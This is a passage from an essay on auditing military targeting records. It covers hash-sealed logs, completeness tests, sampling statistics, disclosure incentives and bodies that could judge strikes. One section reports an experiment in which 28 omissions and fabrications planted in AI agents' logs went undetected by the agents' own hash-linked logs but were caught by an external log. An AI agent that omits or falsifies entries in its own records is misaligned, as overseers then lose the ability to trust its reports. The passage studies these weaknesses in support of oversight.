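The matching hash shows only that nobody has altered the record since the glass box sealed it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) points out that someone could suppress the real data and seal a harmless substitute. The drone's separate hash makes that harder because a forger would have to invent two sets of data that agree. Even then, a phone video from the valley might contradict both.

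Suppose that an hour later the same crew hits a ferry and nobody saves a record. Every record the state lodged still matches its hash, but the set is incomplete. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proved that signatures and hashes cannot solve this problem for software agents, and the same reasoning applies to attacks. The log is identical to the one that would exist if the crew had attacked only the truck. A checker who reads only the log must therefore reach the same verdict in both cases, and a verdict of "complete" would be wrong if the crew also hit the ferry.

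Zhao also reports an experiment on the logs of AI agents, in which Dai and colleagues planted 28 omissions and fabrications. Linking the entries of an agent system's own log with hashes exposed none of them, while a log kept outside that system exposed all 28. The glass box on the drone partly serves as such an outside log, because it detects launches independently of the crew, but it covers only weapons that the state has registered.

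A stricter method is to prevent a weapon from firing until it has stored its record. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) tests this rule on software agents, which cannot act until the record is safely stored. On a battlefield, a faulty disk could stop a crew from shooting down an incoming missile. Commanders would insist on an override, and every use of it would leave a gap in the records.

Outsiders can check for gaps using strikes they have documented themselves. Shabibi, for example, drew on Airwars' records of 217 American strikes in Somalia over four years. Investigators would give the organisation a list of times and places, and the state would have to identify the matching hash for each. If the state had left out a random 10 percent of its attacks, a list of 29 strikes would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one omitted attack.

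Time stamps alone are not enough to show whether a state has left an attack out of its records. In Iran, American forces hit a target roughly every four minutes. If neighbours know only that a missile hit a house between 9:00 and 9:20 p.m., about five time stamps would fall in that interval even if the state had omitted this attack. The state would therefore need to seal the location separately, so that it could reveal it without revealing the rest of the record. It would also have to add a secret random number to the location before computing the hash, because otherwise a computer could find the location by trying every point on the map.

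A state that wanted to cheat would leave out attacks in places without witnesses, so a perfect match for 29 strikes in cities would reveal nothing about whether its records of strikes in the desert were complete. Requiring the hash within minutes of each attack would help, because the state would often have to decide whether to omit an attack before it knew if outsiders would document it. A missing record might also mean that the investigators had blamed the wrong air force. Even so, the test is worth running. Nuclear inspectors similarly check both the correctness and the completeness of what states declare, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

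A complete, unaltered set of records can still show violations. If the operator had said she didn't care whether the objects were pipes or rockets and then fired, the hash would still match, and the recording would be evidence against her. People with legal and military training therefore have to read each record, and they may disagree about whether a score of 71 percent and one tip were enough to justify firing. The same panel should judge both militaries' records, preferably without being told which military each record came from, though the equipment on the screen may often reveal this.

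### How many records to open

Nobody is likely to read the files on 13,000 targets, so the organisation would have to draw a sample. If a share *p* of a military's records show a breach, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of *n* is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of finding one, the organisation must open 59 records if 5 percent show a breach, and 299 if 1 percent do.

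These numbers assume that the organisation draws the sample only after the state has lodged its hashes, that it opens a small part of a complete set, and that the panel recognises every breach it sees. If the panel recognised only half the breaches, it would need 119 records instead of 59. A small campaign requires slightly fewer records, for example 51 if ten of 200 attacks were breaches.

Finding a breach does not show which of two militaries complies better. For that, the organisation has to estimate both rates, and telling 5 percent from 10 percent takes about 435 records from each military:

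*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.075 × 0.925) + 0.842 × √(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90)]² / 0.05² ≈ 435

Here 0.075 is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 sets a 5 percent chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and the 0.842 sets an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if the rates really are 5 and 10 percent. The formula assumes the organisation draws records one at a time. If it saved effort by opening every record from the days it chose, it would need more records, because attacks on the same day may share a mistake.

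If a panel took two days over each record, five panels would need about a year and a half to review 870 records. That is a lot of work, but a treaty organisation could plausibly do it. Smaller differences soon become impractical to detect, since telling 5 percent from 6 percent takes about 8,200 records from each side.

Records that the organisation opens because of a complaint have to be left out of these calculations, since people complain about the worst attacks. If 20 of 50 such records showed breaches, that would not suggest that 40 percent of all attacks were unlawful.

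### What a refusal shows

Gubrud and Altmann expect states to benefit from opening their records, because doing so would let them refute false accusations and encourage other states to comply. It seems to follow that a state that refuses has something to hide.

Economists make this argument more carefully. Suppose five states commit breaches in 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 percent of their attacks, and outsiders know these rates but not which state has which. If all five stay silent, outsiders assume the average, 6 percent, for each. The states at 2 and 4 percent look worse than they are, so they open their records. The average for the remaining three is then 8 percent, which gives the state at 6 percent a reason to open its records too, and then the state at 8 percent does the same. Only the worst state stays silent, and everyone can work out its rate.

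The argument works only if disclosure does little damage to the states that disclose. Suppose that opening its records hurts a state as much as looking 3.5 points worse would. The state at 2 percent still gains by disclosing, because outsiders would otherwise assume 6. The average for the other four then rises to 7 percent, but the state at 4 percent would gain only 3 points by disclosing, so it stays silent. The rest do too, and outsiders can't tell a fairly careful state from the worst one. If the damage were 5 points, no state would disclose.

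Disclosure could easily do that much harm. The tip about the truck may have come from a driver who still works for the rocket unit, and a delay of ten months would not protect him. The state could disclose the video and withhold the tip, but the tip may be what made the attack lawful.

Disclosure also exposes soldiers to prosecution. A state that acts lawfully in 98 percent of its attacks still breaks the law in the other 2 percent, and the records would name the people involved. States could agree to keep the audited records out of criminal trials. Israel has a similar domestic rule. Its soldiers must cooperate with the military's fact-finding body, but according to Binskin, the military police cannot use that body's report and must collect their evidence afresh. Such a rule encourages candour, but victims' relatives may learn what happened without ever seeing a trial. In August 2026, the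 Israeli military decided not to open a criminal investigation into the World Central Kitchen deaths. Britain, Canada and Australia sharply criticised the decision, according to Israel National News.

A state may also distrust an outside judge. In October 2015, an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity MSF. MSF asked for an investigation by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, which required US consent. The United States did not consent, but it did release its own report, and MSF said the American briefing amounted to an admission that US forces had failed to follow the basic laws of war. The refusal was therefore not an attempt to hide everything. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, Britain cited naval secrecy and withheld its orders for a passage through Albanian waters, and the International Court of Justice was similarly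 cautious, drawing no conclusion from the refusal beyond what the events themselves showed.

A state's refusal to disclose targeting records is weak evidence of violations today, but refusing to open a randomly chosen record after promising to do so would be much stronger evidence. Suppose an observer thinks a state is as likely to be compliant as not, and that non-compliant states refuse 90 percent of the time. If compliant states refuse 60 percent of the time, a refusal raises the probability of non-compliance only from 50 to 60 percent. If the states had agreed in advance on a delay, on ways to hide sources and on a panel that both accept, and compliant states then refused only 10 percent of the time, a refusal would raise the probability to 90 percent.

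A few refusals can also make a comparison inconclusive. Suppose one military refuses to open 30 of its 435 records, and 20 of the other 405 show breaches. The true rate for the sample could be anywhere from 4.6 percent, if none of the 30 shows a breach, to 11.5 percent, if they all do. If its rival opened all its records and had a rate of 10 percent, nobody could say which did better. Zhao would call a claim undecidable when a required record is missing, and report a lost record as a separate failing. The panel could do the same and publish both ends of the range. The states should agree beforehand on how many refusals to allow.

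### Who could hold and judge the records

Holding hashes requires much less trust than judging attacks, because a judge has to see secret information. A state could deposit the same hashes with several countries, such as Switzerland, India and Brazil, so that its rivals would not have to rely on any one of them.

| Body | Powers | Use so far | Acceptability to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission | Formal inquiries need both sides' consent, given in advance or for the case | Two missions, both by another legal route | Good in principle, but Russia and Israel do not recognise its authority |
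| UN inquiries | Can start without consent but cannot force a military to open its files | 79 mandates since 1963 | Low among states that expect criticism |
| Treaty body | Whatever its members grant, possibly including inspections | None for military AI | Good among members, but rivals may not join |
| Neutral state | Only what both sides allow | Little | Best for holding hashes |
| National legislature | Can order its own military to keep and hand over records | Regular, with mixed results | Very low as a judge |

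The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission seems well suited to the work, but Additional Protocol I gave it little power to act without consent. It is the only standing body with authority to investigate alleged violations of humanitarian law, its members know that law, and it keeps its findings confidential. It went unused for decades, and after its first mission the ICRC's *The Independent Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission* (2018) asked whether the "Sleeping Beauty" had awoken. Ukraine accepted the Commission's authority in 1990, while Russia withdrew its acceptance in 2019 (Braverman, *Fact-Finding in International Law*, 2026).

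The commission may also offer its "good offices" to help restore respect for the law, and it holds that this does not require every party's consent. It used this power in 2017, after an explosion killed a paramedic on a patrol of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe in eastern Ukraine. OSCE (2017) announced that the investigators had found the patrol was not the target. They still found a violation, because someone had recently laid an anti-tank mine on a road that civilians were known to use. They could conclude this from the physical evidence and the traffic on the road, without the mine-layer's orders.

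The second mission concerned the World Central Kitchen strike. Poland, which had lost a citizen, received a confidential report in October 2024, according to the Polish Government's *Report of the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission* (2025). Braverman thinks militaries are more likely to share what they knew before an attack if they are certain the report will stay confidential. That is plausible, but she could not get the full report on the 2017 explosion. To compare two militaries, the commission could keep the files secret and publish only the number of breaches and refusals. Its use of good offices to avoid the consent rule is also open to challenge, since its own rules mention good offices as a possible step after an inquiry.

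By Braverman's count, only five of the 79 UN inquiries had the express consent of the state where they worked. Inquiries can also criticise both sides in a war. In March 2026, the UN mission on Iran said that the American and Israeli attacks and Iran's retaliation all ran counter to the UN Charter, as Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters. But such missions usually lack the attacker's files. In 2022, a UN commission found that Russia had made indiscriminate attacks on the Ukrainian city of Chernihiv. Braverman objects that the commission had not seen what information the attackers had. This objection is weaker where the weapons were too inaccurate to use in a town, since no secret file would make their use there lawful. She adds that none of the three commissioners was an expert in humanitarian law. The United States and Israel also deny that human rights law applies where humanitarian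 law does, so they are unlikely to open secret files to a human rights body.

A treaty body could have much stronger powers, because states would accept its inspections when they joined. The organisation that Gubrud and Altmann propose would register every remotely operated weapon and regularly check the glass boxes. No such body is in sight. Even a permanent international dialogue on military AI, which would be far less intrusive, is among the ideas that CIGI compares to "screaming into the void".

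Altmann suggests that, before there is any treaty, a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes and confirm on request that a recording is authentic. A neutral state could do this with very little equipment. The Geneva Conventions allow neutral states to act as "protecting powers" that look after one side's interests in a war, but warring states have rarely appointed them.

The World Central Kitchen case suggests that a single state would find it harder to judge the attacks, although the states in that case were the victims' own and not neutral. Binskin met the head of Israel's armed forces and received everything he asked for, but he had no power to compel anyone. A Polish official, quoted in a report that Airwars reproduces, said his country's inquiry had stalled because Israel was not cooperating. When Israel ended its investigation, the Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs summoned the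 Israeli ambassador. A military that can choose its judge after an attack will probably choose a friendly one, so states would have to agree on the judge before any attack happens.

National legislatures have the most power over records, though only over those of their own military. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes several bills in the US Senate. Mark Kelly's bill would make the Pentagon keep records of targeting decisions, and Kirsten Gillibrand's would require ways to audit high-consequence uses of AI. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would also set up a repository of failures in autonomous weapons and other military AI. But the bills give little guidance on what the military must keep to reconstruct a decision made with AI, and few of them require it to monitor civilian harm. The Pentagon could therefore log every crash of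 a classifier without recording a case in which it worked normally and marked a family's car as a target.

Russia would not trust a verdict from Congress, and Russia's parliament is hardly an independent check on its army. But Congress could order the Pentagon to lodge a hash of every targeting record with a neutral state, without waiting for Russia or China to do the same. To hide the times and number of attacks, the Pentagon could combine each day's hashes into a single code, a technique Brömme recommends for busy systems. Outsiders would then find it harder to check for missing records. Lodging hashes would reveal very little and would not commit the United States to opening any file. The practice would have to start before the next war, because a hash lodged years after an attack cannot show that the record is the original.
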